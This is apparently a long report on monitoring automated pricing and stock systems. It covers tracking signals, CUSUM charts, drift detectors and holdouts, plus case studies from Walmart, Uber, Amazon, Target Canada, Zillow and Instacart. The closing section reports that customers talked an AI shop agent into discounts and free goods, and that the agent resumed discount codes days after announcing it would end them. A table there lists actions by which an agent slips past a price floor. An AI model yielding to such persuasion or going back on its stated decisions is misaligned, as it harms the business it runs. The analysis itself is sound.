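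Another version replaces the running total with a smoothed error, αe + (1 − α) × the previous smoothed error. Baylor University's *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* calls this Trigg's tracking signal, after D. W. Trigg's 1964 paper. With an α of 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.5. In the example, this signal reaches only 0.36 by week 5.

In Gardner's simulations with the same α values, the running total took an average of 8.4 periods to detect a change of one standard deviation, and the smoothed error took 12.7. For a change half that size, the running total took 18 periods and the smoothed error took 57. The smoothed error was about one period faster for very large changes. It is slow to detect small ones because the errors shrink as the forecast moves towards the new level of sales, so the smoothed error can fade before it reaches the threshold, while the running total keeps the earlier errors.

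Gardner recommends the running total for fast-selling or expensive items. He prefers the smoothed error for slow or cheap ones, since a small change in their sales may not be worth a planner's time. But *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) used different performance measures and found the smoothed error substantially better. It also warns that published limits can give false-alarm rates very different from the advertised ones. A retailer can choose between the signals for its own goods by running both on past sales and counting the alarms.

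### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories had a similar problem decades earlier. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart in a memo in May 1924, according to NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of the US standards agency's engineering statistics handbook. His chart raises an alarm when a measurement x is more than three standard deviations σ from its usual average μ:

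x < μ − 3σ or x > μ + 3σ.

For the example item, that means weekly sales below 55 or above 145.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations over time. It first converts each measurement to standard deviations, z = (x − μ)/σ, and then updates one sum for increases and one for decreases:

- U = max(0, previous U + z − k);
- D = max(0, previous D − z − k).

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when either of its two cumulative sums exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the firm wants to detect, and h is usually 4 or 5. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control* that this choice of k detects that shift fastest among all charts with the same false-alarm rate.

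The table shows NIST's figures for the average number of measurements before an alarm, with k at 0.5.

| Test | No shift (false alarm) | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma chart | 371 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 336 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 930 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

The false-alarm figures aren't quite comparable, because the three-sigma chart's 371 covers alarms in both directions, while the CUSUM figures appear to cover only one. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an online textbook chapter, gives 465 for a two-sided CUSUM with h = 5, which is half of 930. The two-sided figure for h = 4 should likewise be about 168. With weekly data, a two-sided CUSUM with h = 5 therefore gives a false alarm about every nine years and detects a one-sigma shift in about ten weeks. The three-sigma chart gives a false alarm every seven years and takes 44 weeks to detect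 the same shift.

CUSUM is faster because it adds up deviations from week to week. The total effect of a lasting shift grows in proportion to the number of weeks, while chance variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number. After ten weeks, a one-sigma shift has added ten standard deviations to the total, and chance has typically added or removed about three. The three-sigma chart uses each week's value alone, so a one-sigma shift is always the same size as the noise. CUSUM also subtracts k each week. With k at 0.5, the sum rises by an average of 0.5 a week after the shift and reaches 5 in about ten weeks. If nothing has changed, subtracting k keeps pulling the sum back towards zero.

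Extra rules, such as an alarm after eight measurements in a row on the same side of the average, can make the three-sigma chart more sensitive. NIST reports that a common set of such rules, the Western Electric rules, increases false alarms to one in about 92 measurements. It is better to restart the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero after someone corrects a fault, in case the correction didn't work. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the detection time for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 measurements to about 6.4, with only slightly more frequent false alarms.

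The choice of what to measure matters too. In the earlier case, the software lowers the price by 2% a week. Leaving chance aside, if weekly profit has a standard deviation of $150, a CUSUM of profit with h at 5 raises an alarm only in week 21, because profit hardly changes at first. A CUSUM of units sold raises one in week 7, but it signals an increase in sales, which a manager may take as good news. The shop would do better to compare sales with what it expected at the price it charged, and to monitor the price itself.

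The published detection times assume independent measurements with a known average, but shop sales are affected by seasons, promotions and runs of bad weather. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports false-alarm rates between 68% and 99% when alarm thresholds set on shuffled data were applied to two datasets in their real order. Some of these alarms came from dependence between observations and some from real changes in the data. Setting the thresholds on data in the real order removed the false alarms but left almost no ability to detect a change that the researchers had added. A shop should therefore chart the difference between actual sales and a seasonal forecast, and test its thresholds on several past years.

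The shop should also avoid updating the average too often. If it recalculates μ from the last 13 weeks, a lasting fall in sales will bring μ down to the new level within a quarter, long before the three-sigma chart is likely to detect the fall.

### Newer drift detectors

In machine learning, "concept drift" usually means a change in how a model's inputs relate to the outcome it predicts. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) explains that most detectors apply the older tests to the model's errors. The Page–Hinkley test accumulates deviations, as CUSUM does, and DDM puts control limits on the error rate. ADWIN compares the averages of newer and older data and adjusts how much past data it uses.

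Cerqueira and colleagues inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and compared 14 detectors. SEED and STEPD were the most consistent, and most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones. A detector that monitored only the inputs was the best at detecting when the researchers reordered those inputs, but one of the worst when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed. In a shop, such a detector might flag a new mix of products but miss that customers had become more sensitive to price. The researchers first shuffled the data, which removed any seasonal patterns, so the results may be too optimistic for retail.

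Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 datasets with default settings, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while Page–Hinkley and DDM gave fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to adjust each detector until it gave no false alarms on unchanging data. DDM still gave false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley gave none, but then missed every change in one standard test, where ADWIN missed 60%. The detector that the paper promotes as its own had a perfect score. Neither Cerqueira and colleagues nor Iovine and colleagues tested the detectors on a retailer's prices or orders, so their results give a shop little reason to replace CUSUM with something more complicated.

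### Errors that the sales records hide

Some drift doesn't affect recorded sales, so no statistical test of those sales can detect it better than chance. In the earlier example of an item stuck at its $25 ceiling, sales at that price looked the same whether the elasticity was 1.5, which makes $25 the best permitted price, or 2, which makes it $5 too high. If a test based only on those sales gives a false alarm 1% of the time when the price is right, it also has only a 1% chance of raising an alarm when the price is wrong.

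For factories, NIST uses "in control" to mean only that a process is predictable. By that definition, an item that sells steadily at the wrong price is in control.

Censored demand is worse, because the recorded forecast error falls as the problem grows. In the earlier example, it fell towards zero as the shop turned more customers away. Iovine and colleagues treat drift detection as one-sided, with detectors responding only when errors increase, so a detector of this kind would raise no alarm at any point in that example.

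Random price variation solves the first problem because the two elasticities produce different sales at other prices. The shop must choose at random which weeks get those prices, since a manager who cuts the price only when business is slow will mislead the software.

A holdout is a randomly chosen set of items, shops or periods that the algorithm doesn't control, and it can reveal both errors. For example, the holdout shops might use the last manager-approved price list and carry 40 extra units of stock. In a strong week they sell 120 units, while the shops under the algorithm's control sell out at 82.5. The gap appears even though each group's own records look normal.

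A holdout comparison won't show an error that both groups share, such as the same wrong unit cost. The groups can also affect each other. When the algorithm raises the price of one shampoo, some customers switch to a held-out brand, which inflates that brand's sales. Holding out whole shops reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare. The holdout's prices also need occasional updates. Otherwise, the algorithm will look good only because it is being compared with outdated prices.

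### How large a holdout has to be

For two groups of equal size, the number of observations needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ², or about 16σ²/Δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of profit per observation and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference.

Suppose each observation is the profit from one item in one shop for one week. Retail profits vary widely between items, so assume the standard deviation equals the mean. To detect a 1% difference, σ/Δ is 100, and each group needs about 16 × 100², or 160,000 observations. A 5% difference needs 6,400 and a 25% difference needs 256. Holdouts can therefore detect large losses quickly, but they need far more observations to detect small ones.

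If the average observation earns $100 and the algorithm is 1% better than the old price list, each held-out observation costs $1, so holding out 160,000 of them costs $160,000. That is cheap for a chain with 10 million observations a year, because a 1% improvement is worth $10 million a year. A single shop with 200 items has 10,400 observations a year and would need about 31 years to fill both groups.

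If the rest of the business is much larger than the holdout, the holdout needs only about 80,000 observations instead of 160,000. Comparing each item with its own past profit also reduces the number needed. If past profit explains 80% of the variation, the 160,000 falls to 32,000. Repeated observations of the same item raise the number needed, because an item that does well one week usually does well the next. Fifty weeks of data on one item therefore contain less information than one week of data on 50 items.

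### Signals from the guardrails

A firm's limits also produce data, some of which shows what the algorithm would have done without them. The firm can plot each of the following figures on a CUSUM chart.

If the binding rate rises because the ceiling is changing more prices, costs may have gone up or the software may be underestimating how sensitive customers are to price. The firm should count floors and ceilings separately, because a fall in one can hide a rise in the other. A low rate doesn't prove that prices are good, because an outdated floor rarely binds and software trained to stay within its limits, like Alibaba's, reaches them less often even when its prices are bad.

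The simplest way to find a slow slide is to measure distance from the anchor, which is the gap between the price and its reference as a share of the reference. With a reference of $20 and a warning at 15%, the shop whose price falls by 2% a week gets a warning in week 9, when the price is $16.68. But if the system resets the reference to the current price every month, the distance stays small however far the price moves. An average over many items can also hide large gaps, because if half the prices are 20% too high and half are 20% too low, the errors cancel out, so the firm should also count the items near the edge of their range.

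A rising escalation rate means more cases look unusual, perhaps because of a new competitor or a broken data feed. A falling rate could mean the software has improved or become overconfident, or that someone has raised a threshold. If escalation depends on recorded forecast error, the rate falls as stockouts hide more demand from the sales records.

The override rate shows how often people disagree with the software, but the direction of their changes is often more useful than the rate itself. If 80% of overrides lower the price, either the software's prices are too high or the managers have a habit of discounting, as at Zara. A low rate may only reflect the complacency described earlier.

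The age of a limit is the time since a person last checked it. An old limit is worth reviewing, particularly if costs have changed, but a legal cap can be ten years old and still correct. A recent date can be misleading if a manager renewed 400 limits with one click. The firm can avoid this by recording the unit cost at the last review and flagging any limit whose item's unit cost has since risen by more than, say, 5%.

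All five figures can look normal when the software has settled on a wrong price in the middle of the permitted range, such as the $18 in the earlier example of incomplete learning. Detecting that error requires varying prices or using a holdout.

### A schedule for the example item

More frequent checks aren't always better, because detection times and false-alarm rates depend on the number of measurements. In a shop that is open 70 hours a week, a three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about every five weeks if it tracks hourly sales, but about every seven years if it tracks weekly sales. Hourly checks should therefore raise an alarm only for events that almost never happen by chance. If the item's 100 weekly sales are spread evenly over opening hours, six opening hours in a row without a sale will happen by chance only about once a year.

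| Frequency | What the shop checks | What the check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | The price is between $12 and $25; the recorded unit cost is within 10% of the last confirmed figure; the item has sold in the past six opening hours | Sudden cost changes, failed limits, and an empty shelf that the stock record shows as full |
| Weekly | The tracking signal for the forecast; a CUSUM of sales against expected sales at the current price; the distance from the $20 reference; whether the item sold out; binding, escalation and override rates | A lasting one-sigma change in demand, in about ten weeks; a 2% weekly price slide, in week 9; the conditions for censored demand, in the first week that the item sells out |
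| Quarterly | A count of the shelf; every limit against the current cost; a price test or holdout comparison | Smaller stock errors, outdated limits, and a wrong estimate of how customers respond to price |

The shop could run the price test for nine weeks, charging $16 in some weeks and $24 in the others, in random order. That is enough to distinguish an elasticity of 1.5 from one of 2. Both prices are between the floor and the ceiling, but the shop would have to suspend its 5% rate limit. The test would cost about $400 in lost profit, or 3% of what the item earns in a quarter. The shop would be wise to test a different sample of its items each quarter, starting with those whose prices have barely moved.

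## How have firms monitored these systems, and what did they miss?

A large retailer has to monitor millions of items, too many to chart by hand, as well as the data behind their prices. Few firms have described how they do this, though Walmart and Uber have published detailed accounts of their systems. Most of what is known about the systems at Amazon, Target, Zillow and Instacart comes from former employees, lawsuits and outside investigators.

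### Walmart: one wrong price among millions

In *Anomaly Detection for an E-commerce Pricing System*, Ramakrishnan and Li (2019) describe anomaly-detection software they built with two colleagues at Walmart. The company's online algorithm priced tens of millions of products and made over a million price updates a day. It relied on distributors' costs, competitors' prices and prices in Walmart's own stores, any of which could be wrong. An error in the price of a download code for a computer game could lose Walmart a lot of money within minutes, with no way to recover it.

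The obvious test is to flag any price more than a few standard deviations from the item's past average. Online prices change so much that this produces many false alarms. The team's simplest model instead compares the price, and four related figures such as the average past price, with the item's cost. It takes the logarithm of each ratio and calculates a score,

A = Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ²,

where xᵢ is the logarithm of ratio i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its average and standard deviation among comparable items, such as those in the same department. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software flags the item. It also uses the separate terms to suggest to the reviewer which figure may be wrong.

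Suppose prices in the $20 example item's department are typically twice the cost, and the logarithm of the price-to-cost ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3. If a misplaced decimal point turns the price into $2, the logarithm is 7.7 standard deviations below average and adds 59 to the score. After 20 weeks of the 2% cuts in the earlier example, the price is $13.35, and the logarithm is only 1.3 standard deviations below average and adds 1.8. A check like this is much better at catching typing errors than drift, and Ramakrishnan and Li say they were mainly looking for items that are unusual at a particular moment.

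The team also trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 121 features and a set of known errors. They tested both models on about 1.07 million items, of which 0.1% were known errors. The random forest found 94% of the errors, and 94% of its alarms were correct. The simple model found 23%, and 29% of its alarms were correct. But Walmart's detection system had flagged about a third of the known errors, and staff had noticed the rest. Errors that nobody had noticed weren't in the test, so the 94% is probably too optimistic.

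Walmart used the models in two checks. The first examined new prices before they went live and had to answer in less than a millisecond. The random forest took over 200 milliseconds to check one item, so the team used the simple model. If a suspicious price could do serious damage, the system kept the old price and alerted a specialist in that category of goods, who could correct the data or set a price by hand. The second check ran once a day on the whole catalogue, used both models, and sent the most important cases to a review team that could handle only a fixed number.

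The software ranked the cases by how much money it estimated each error could lose. For a price that is too low, it multiplied the stock by the largest gap between the price and the other main figures for the item, such as its cost and average past price. For a price that is too high, it multiplied the stock by the smallest of these figures. It then used the larger of the two results. With 140 units of the example item in stock, a price of $2 has an estimated loss of $2,520 (140 × $18), while prices of $30 and $200 both have an estimated loss of $1,400 (140 × $10). The estimate is easy to calculate because it needs no forecast of demand, but it doesn't account for the size of an overcharge or how fast the item sells.

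In its first two months, the daily check generated 5,205 alerts, and staff resolved 1,625 of them (31%). A review typically took one to two weeks, so a wrong price could stay on the site long after the software had flagged it. Of the resolved alerts, 53.5% were real errors, below the team's target of 80%.

The team then rechecked 100 of the alerts that reviewers had marked as false and found that about 49% were real. Reviewers had been dismissing alerts about wrong competitor prices whenever the item's own price and cost were correct, even though the wrong data could affect its price later. If the same share applies to all the dismissed alerts, 76.2% of the resolved alerts were real. Even this adjusted figure is slightly below the target, although the paper concludes that the system reached the desired precision. Walmart also used reviewers' verdicts to train later models, so these mistakes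 could have trained them not to flag wrong competitor prices.

Ramakrishnan and Li acknowledge that they couldn't measure how many errors the system missed, since reviewers saw only flagged items. They also couldn't say how often the live check blocked a correct price, because nobody had reviewed those alerts thoroughly.

### Uber: records with a piece missing

Walmart's check examines one item at a time, while Uber built a system that looks for changes across a whole set of records. Uber built it after an incident described in *D3* (2023), a post on the company's engineering blog. Fares have several components, such as surge charges and tolls, and an experiment in the app changed how they were recorded. As a result, one component was missing from the records for 10% of sessions in key US cities. Uber used these records to train its fare models. A data scientist found the problem by hand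 after 45 days.

Uber also reviewed its data incidents from 2022. Partial losses of data took five times as long to detect, on average, as failures of the systems that move or store the data. An empty table usually stops a report or a model from working, so someone investigates, but reports and models keep running when a tenth of one column is missing. According to the company, checking individual columns for unusual values could have caught almost half of the incidents.

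D3, short for Dataset Drift Detector, does this automatically. Every day it calculates statistics for the most-used columns, such as the share of blank entries, the average, and the highest and lowest percentiles. It predicts a normal range for each statistic from the past 90 days and sends an alert if the latest value is outside that range.

D3 can also calculate the statistics separately for each city and each version of the app. Suppose a faulty update raises the share of blank entries from 1% to 50% in a city with 2% of Uber's trips. The national share would rise only from 1% to about 2%, which a person checking national figures could easily miss.

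By February 2023, Uber was monitoring more than 300 datasets with D3, its system for detecting data drift. It reports that D3 had found more than six problems in data on fares and the marketplace, and that the average time to detect a problem had fallen to two days. Uber describes this as over 20 times faster, but the comparison is with one particularly bad incident that took 45 days to detect. The average also excludes any problems that D3 never found. Uber also estimates, from its own simulation, that early detection saved tens of millions of dollars in revenue. In that simulation, corrupting a fare component in 30% of sessions reduced the extra bookings being measured by 0.23%.

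D3 can still miss slow changes because its forecasts adjust to trends. This prevents false alarms when business grows but can make a gradual fault look normal. If the share of blank entries rose by 0.1 percentage points a day, it would be 9 points higher after 90 days, close to the size of the original incident, and D3 might never raise an alarm. A fixed limit, such as an alert whenever 5% of entries are blank, would catch it. D3 also turns off alerts for statistics that are too erratic to predict, so Uber needs another way to check those.

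### Amazon: measuring how little people intervene

Amazon monitored its staff's interventions as well as its software's forecasts. In 2012 its leaders began to ask whether software could take over forecasting, pricing and purchasing from "vendor managers", the employees who bought goods from particular brands. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes how engineers tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what had happened under human buyers. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, and many sold only occasionally.

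The programme became known as "Hands off the Wheel" in 2015. Senior managers set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that software should perform alone. The company discouraged manual interventions and required a category manager's approval for some of them.

*Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (Los Angeles Times, 2018), a Bloomberg article based on accounts from current and former employees, reports that overriding Amazon's software was once easy. If a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign, a manager could order more stock. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify the decision, and the pressure to automate made people reluctant to do it.

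Asking for a reason is sensible because it should discourage hunches. The target is more doubtful because it measures how often people intervene, not whether they were right. Suppose managers override 10% of orders, half of them correctly, and the target reduces overrides to 2%. The company gains if the bad overrides disappear and loses if managers stop reporting advertising campaigns, but the dashboard shows the same number in both cases. The Zalando experiments showed that blocking overrides can raise or lower profit, depending on which ones a firm blocks. Amazon could have reported the profit or loss from past overrides alongside the number of overrides.

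Former Amazon employees mostly speak well of the software. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg, "It's a better model." On its corporate website, Amazon says the purpose is to move people from routine tasks to building new products. Neither account gives forecast errors before and after the change, so we can't work out what fewer interventions cost or saved. Amazon's undated recruitment page, *Retail Pricing Systems*, describes pricing strategies that keep evolving "to require less human input".

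Amazon still relied on people to find faults in the data. In one case, its software kept making bad forecasts for some basic fashion products. Ralf Herbrich, the director of machine learning, thought white socks should be easy to predict and ordered a review of the inputs, according to TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, another excerpt from Kantrowitz's book. The review found 58,000 colour categories, many of them caused by misspellings. The forecasts recovered after Amazon standardized the colours.

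The misspellings had presumably split the sales history of similar socks into many small pieces. If a manager had corrected the sock order by hand every week, the forecast would still have been wrong. Herbrich said that vendor managers increasingly correct the algorithm's inputs instead of its orders. In the larger of the two car-parts experiments, people also added value when they changed the inputs. Kantrowitz doesn't say how long the sock forecasts had been wrong or what the mistake cost.

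### Target Canada: staff who could improve their own score

Target, a US retail chain, opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013, and shoppers soon complained on social media about empty shelves. Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* explains what went wrong, drawing on interviews by the magazine Canadian Business with close to 30 former employees. All of them spoke anonymously, and Target declined to comment on specific issues.

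Target's replenishment system ordered more of a product from the distribution centres when a store ran out. The company judged its business analysts, many of them just out of school, by the share of their products in stock, and a vice-president phoned them when the figure was low. Some analysts discovered that if they switched off automatic replenishment for a product, the system stopped reporting it as out of stock.

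Suppose an analyst has 200 products and 60 are missing from the shelves, so the in-stock rate is 70%. If the analyst switches off replenishment for 50 of those 60, the system reports only 10 as missing and the rate rises to 95%. But the distribution centres no longer receive requests for those 50 products, so their shelves are likely to stay empty. An incorrect stock record can also stop orders for an empty shelf, but in that case nobody benefits from leaving the record wrong.

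Employees at Target's Canadian stores phoned head office to ask why they had no stock, while head office's software often showed the products as available. In 2014, over a year after the first stores opened, a small group of employees found the items for which replenishment had been switched off. Mark Schindele, who took over the Canadian business that year, ordered the replenishment function fully activated, which showed that the true in-stock rates were very low. Target then built a tool that recorded when someone turned replenishment off and whether there was a legitimate reason, such as the end of a season. The company also took the controls away from analysts for some products.

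Two people involved in the discovery said some analysts may have made honest mistakes because the software was new to the company. The switch can't explain all the empty shelves. Investigators had estimated in 2012 that only about 30% of the information in Target Canada's main product database was accurate, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States. In the first three test stores, the company itself had turned off automatic replenishment because of the bad data.

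Target left Canada in 2015 and wrote off $5.4 billion, according to *Why Target failed in Canada* (Wahba, 2015). It is impossible to tell how much of this loss came from the analysts' behaviour. The more general problem is that the analysts controlled the switch that determined their own score. If store staff had counted a random sample of shelves each week, the analysts couldn't have changed the result.

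### Zillow Offers: results that arrive months late

A measure can mislead even if nobody manipulates it, especially if it describes decisions from several months ago. Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold houses. It used an algorithm to help decide what to offer, and needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead, according to Carlson (2021), in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow’s real estate stumbles*.

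Zillow's figures in the timeline come from its results announcement (Zillow, 2021), its *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021) and Michigan Public (2021), which reported how many homes the company bought and sold. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) describes the pause in October. The allegations come from an investor class action, which U.S. District Court (2022) and Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* summarize.

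| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2020 | Zillow's inventory is worth $491 million | Company accounts |
| 25 February 2021 | In some markets, Zillow starts making initial offers without a pricing expert | Company announcement, as investors describe it |
| June 2021 | Zillow misses its target for buying homes because its algorithms underestimate price growth | Investors' allegation |
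| July to September 2021 | Zillow buys 9,680 homes and sells 3,032 | Company figures |
| 30 September 2021 | Inventory has reached $3.76 billion | Company accounts |
| October 2021 | Zillow stops signing new purchase contracts, citing a renovation backlog | Company announcement |
| 2 November 2021 | Zillow writes off $304 million, expects to lose another $240 million to $265 million, and closes the business | Company announcement |

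In November the chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts, saying that home prices had been far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow (2021) told investors on an earnings call that it had aimed to keep its results within two percentage points of its target, and that its forecasts had been wrong in both directions. The market had also changed quickly, with annual growth in the number of homes sold in the $250,000 to $500,000 price range falling from 48% in May to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021).

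The investors say Zillow deliberately overpaid for homes. Their complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), alleges that the company decided its model was pricing homes too low to meet its purchase targets. Zillow then started "Project Ketchup", a plan to catch up with its competitors. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (U.S. District Court, 2024) summarizes allegations that managers added "overlays" that raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. The investors also allege that Zillow was overriding its model while telling the market it had improved it.

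The size of the write-off gives a rough test of this explanation. Before the write-off, the inventory would have been worth about $4.06 billion, so Zillow wrote off about 7.5% of it. The overlays could account for most of that if every home had received the full 7%, or about 40% of it if the average was 3%. These shares are approximate because the calculation treats all the homes alike, although some were older purchases.

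Renovation capacity is the weakest of the three explanations for the write-off, though it was the one Zillow gave in October. A backlog doesn't explain why the company had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. But the backlog did delay sales, and longer delays require forecasting prices further ahead. Zillow's revenue from homes that quarter was $1.2 billion, below the $1.45 billion it had predicted, and it blamed capacity for most of the shortfall.

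Forecast error and higher bids probably combined to make Zillow's offers too high. A model that has learned from years of moderate growth will price homes too low during a boom, and a 7% overlay can be a reasonable correction. Once growth slows, the same overlay makes the offers too high. The overlay was therefore also a forecast, made by people, and it adjusted prices upward, which was the type of adjustment that most often did harm in the studies of supply-chain forecasts. Zillow could measure how much each error contributed if it recorded the model's offer, the final offer and the eventual sale price for every home.

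Zillow's measures would have been slow to reveal overpayment. According to the investors, the company tracked both the number of homes it bought and its profit per home, and it reported two consecutive quarters of good profits per home. House prices were rising by nearly 20% a year at the time. At that rate, if Zillow paid $420,000 for a house worth $400,000, the house would be worth about $425,000 four months later, and the purchase would look fine before renovation and selling costs. If prices stopped rising, the same purchase would lose $20,000 before those costs. The number of purchases is known immediately, but a company can always increase it by offering more.

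A company can overpay for houses even if its pricing model is right on average, because sellers are more likely to accept offers that are too high. If half of the offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and only sellers with the high offers accept, the company overpays by 5% on every house it buys. It should therefore check the model's accuracy on the houses it bought.

A cap on the total value of unsold homes would have limited the loss, whichever of these explanations is right. Zillow's inventory grew more than sevenfold in nine months. If a cap had kept it at $1.5 billion, a 7.5% write-off would have cost about $113 million.

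The lawsuit may not show which explanation is right. The court allowed the investors to sue as a group in August 2024, but that doesn't mean it accepted their allegations. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* says a trial is due in September 2027, and RISMedia reports that Zillow has appealed to the US Supreme Court. An undated item in Online Marketplaces' *Court Dismisses "Baseless" Taylor V Zillow Lawsuit For Deficient Claims* says Zillow has agreed to settle a class action over the business for $212 million. If this is the same case, the evidence may never be tested at trial.

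### Instacart: a price test that customers didn't know about

Instacart, an online grocery platform, deliberately showed different customers different prices for the same goods from the same store at the same time. It ran these tests with software from Eversight, a price-testing company it had bought in 2022, and the software recorded which customers made a purchase. In December 2025, Consumer Reports, a consumer organization, and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative made the tests widely known.

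CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* reports on an investigation that found identical baskets cost some shoppers up to 23% more. The groups behind the investigation estimated that this could add up to about $1,200 a year for a family of four. The two figures probably describe different gaps, since a 23% difference would come to $1,200 a year for a family that spends only about $100 a week on groceries.

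Instacart disputed the findings. It said that the $1,200 reflected an "atypical" basket in which every item had the largest possible price difference, and that it didn't use personal data to set prices. According to the Los Angeles Times, Instacart described the experiments as tests that randomly assigned shoppers to groups. High and low prices largely cancel out over a year if each shopper gets a new random price for each item, but not if a shopper stays in the expensive group. Later in December, Instacart announced that it would stop letting retailers use the technology to charge customers different prices for identical items.

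A seller learns faster by showing different shoppers two prices at the same time than by alternating the prices weekly, because a rainy week affects both groups equally. But shoppers were angry or confused that people paid different prices, and a seller can't see this reaction in sales data while shoppers don't know about the differences, so the test would have continued to look successful. A seller can avoid the problem by charging everyone the same price and changing it from week to week, or by varying prices between stores, although shoppers may also object to differences between nearby stores.

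### Who noticed first

The table compares the cases. The costs are not directly comparable, because some are accounting losses and others are companies' own estimates.

| Firm | What went wrong | Who noticed it | How long it took | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Wrong prices, costs and competitor data | Software, then reviewers | Usually one to two weeks to review an alert | Not published |
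| Uber | A fare component missing from 10% of sessions | A data scientist | 45 days | Millions of dollars, by Uber's estimate |
| Amazon | Bad forecasts for basic clothing | The director of machine learning | Not published | Not published |
| Target Canada | Replenishment switched off | Shoppers and store staff saw the empty shelves; head-office employees found this cause | Over a year after the first stores opened | Part of a $5.4 billion write-off |
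| Zillow | Homes bought for more than they would sell for | The company, when it compared purchase prices with new estimates | Announced about a month after the quarter ended | $304 million, plus $240 million to $265 million expected |
| Instacart | Different prices for the same goods at the same time | Outside investigators | At most about three years after it bought the software | Not published; it ended the tests |

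Walmart was the only one of these firms where an automatic check found the problem first. Uber built its detector because a person had found the earlier fault by chance or persistence, and Herbrich ordered the review at Amazon because he expected socks to be easy. At Target, store staff knew about the empty shelves long before head office had a correct figure. A retailer could use this kind of knowledge by escalating a problem when stores call about it repeatedly or when complaints concern the same product.

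The comparison is weak evidence of how often monitoring works, because outsiders hear mostly about expensive failures. Ramakrishnan and Li knew of no earlier paper about detecting errors in a large online pricing system. The more recent of the two detailed company accounts, Uber's, was published in 2023.

Newer information about these firms has come mainly from investigators and courts. In January 2026 a judge approved a $39 million settlement between Opendoor, another company that buys and resells homes, and investors who claimed it had misled them about its pricing algorithm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026).

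More evidence may come from a lawsuit over Project Nessie, a pricing tool that Amazon has abandoned. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon used it to find products whose prices it could raise because competitors were likely to follow, and made over $1 billion in excess profit. Amazon says that it built the tool as a safeguard, to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it didn't work as intended. The trial is due in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times. Amazon's internal records could show what the tool did to prices and whether anyone at the company was checking.

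## What changes when the algorithm is a language-model agent?

Most of the systems described so far produce a number, such as a price or an order quantity. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, a web browser and a checkout system, which it uses to pursue a goal over many steps. An agent that runs a shop can set prices and order stock, but also refund a customer, find a new supplier or agree to a contract. Customers can talk to it, and some will try to persuade it to give them a better deal.

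Using a language model doesn't create this problem by itself. Alibaba's AIGP is a language model, but it can only change a discount rate, so two hard limits cover everything it does. When an agent can take many kinds of action, a limit on one number doesn't restrict the others. For example, if the system blocks any listed price below $12 for the $20 example item, which costs the shop $10, that rule doesn't limit the agent's other actions.

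| What the agent does | What the customer pays | Does the floor block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the item at $8 | $8 | Yes |
| Lists it at $20 and issues a 60% discount code | $8 | Only if the system also checks the amount paid |
| Sells it for $20, refunds the money and lets the customer keep it | Nothing | No |
| Sells $20 of store credit for $1 and accepts the credit as payment | $1 | No |
| Promises a customer 100 units at $8 each next month | $8 each | No, because the promise is in a message |

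A cap on the total value of discounts, refunds, credit and free goods would cover the middle three. If the cap is 5% of revenue and the item brings in $2,000 a week, the agent can give away at most $100 a week. The promise needs a separate rule, such as holding any message that commits the shop to a future price until a person approves it.

### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic let its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, working with the start-up Andon Labs. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, researched products online, set prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

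The shop lost money. Its customers, who were Anthropic employees, talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods. When tungsten cubes became popular, the agent quoted prices without research and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. The largest drop in the shop's value followed a big purchase of the cubes.

The agent also offered employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. On an item that costs $10 and sells for $20, that discount halves the profit. After an employee pointed out the problem, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it resumed them within days. It could also be too passive. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

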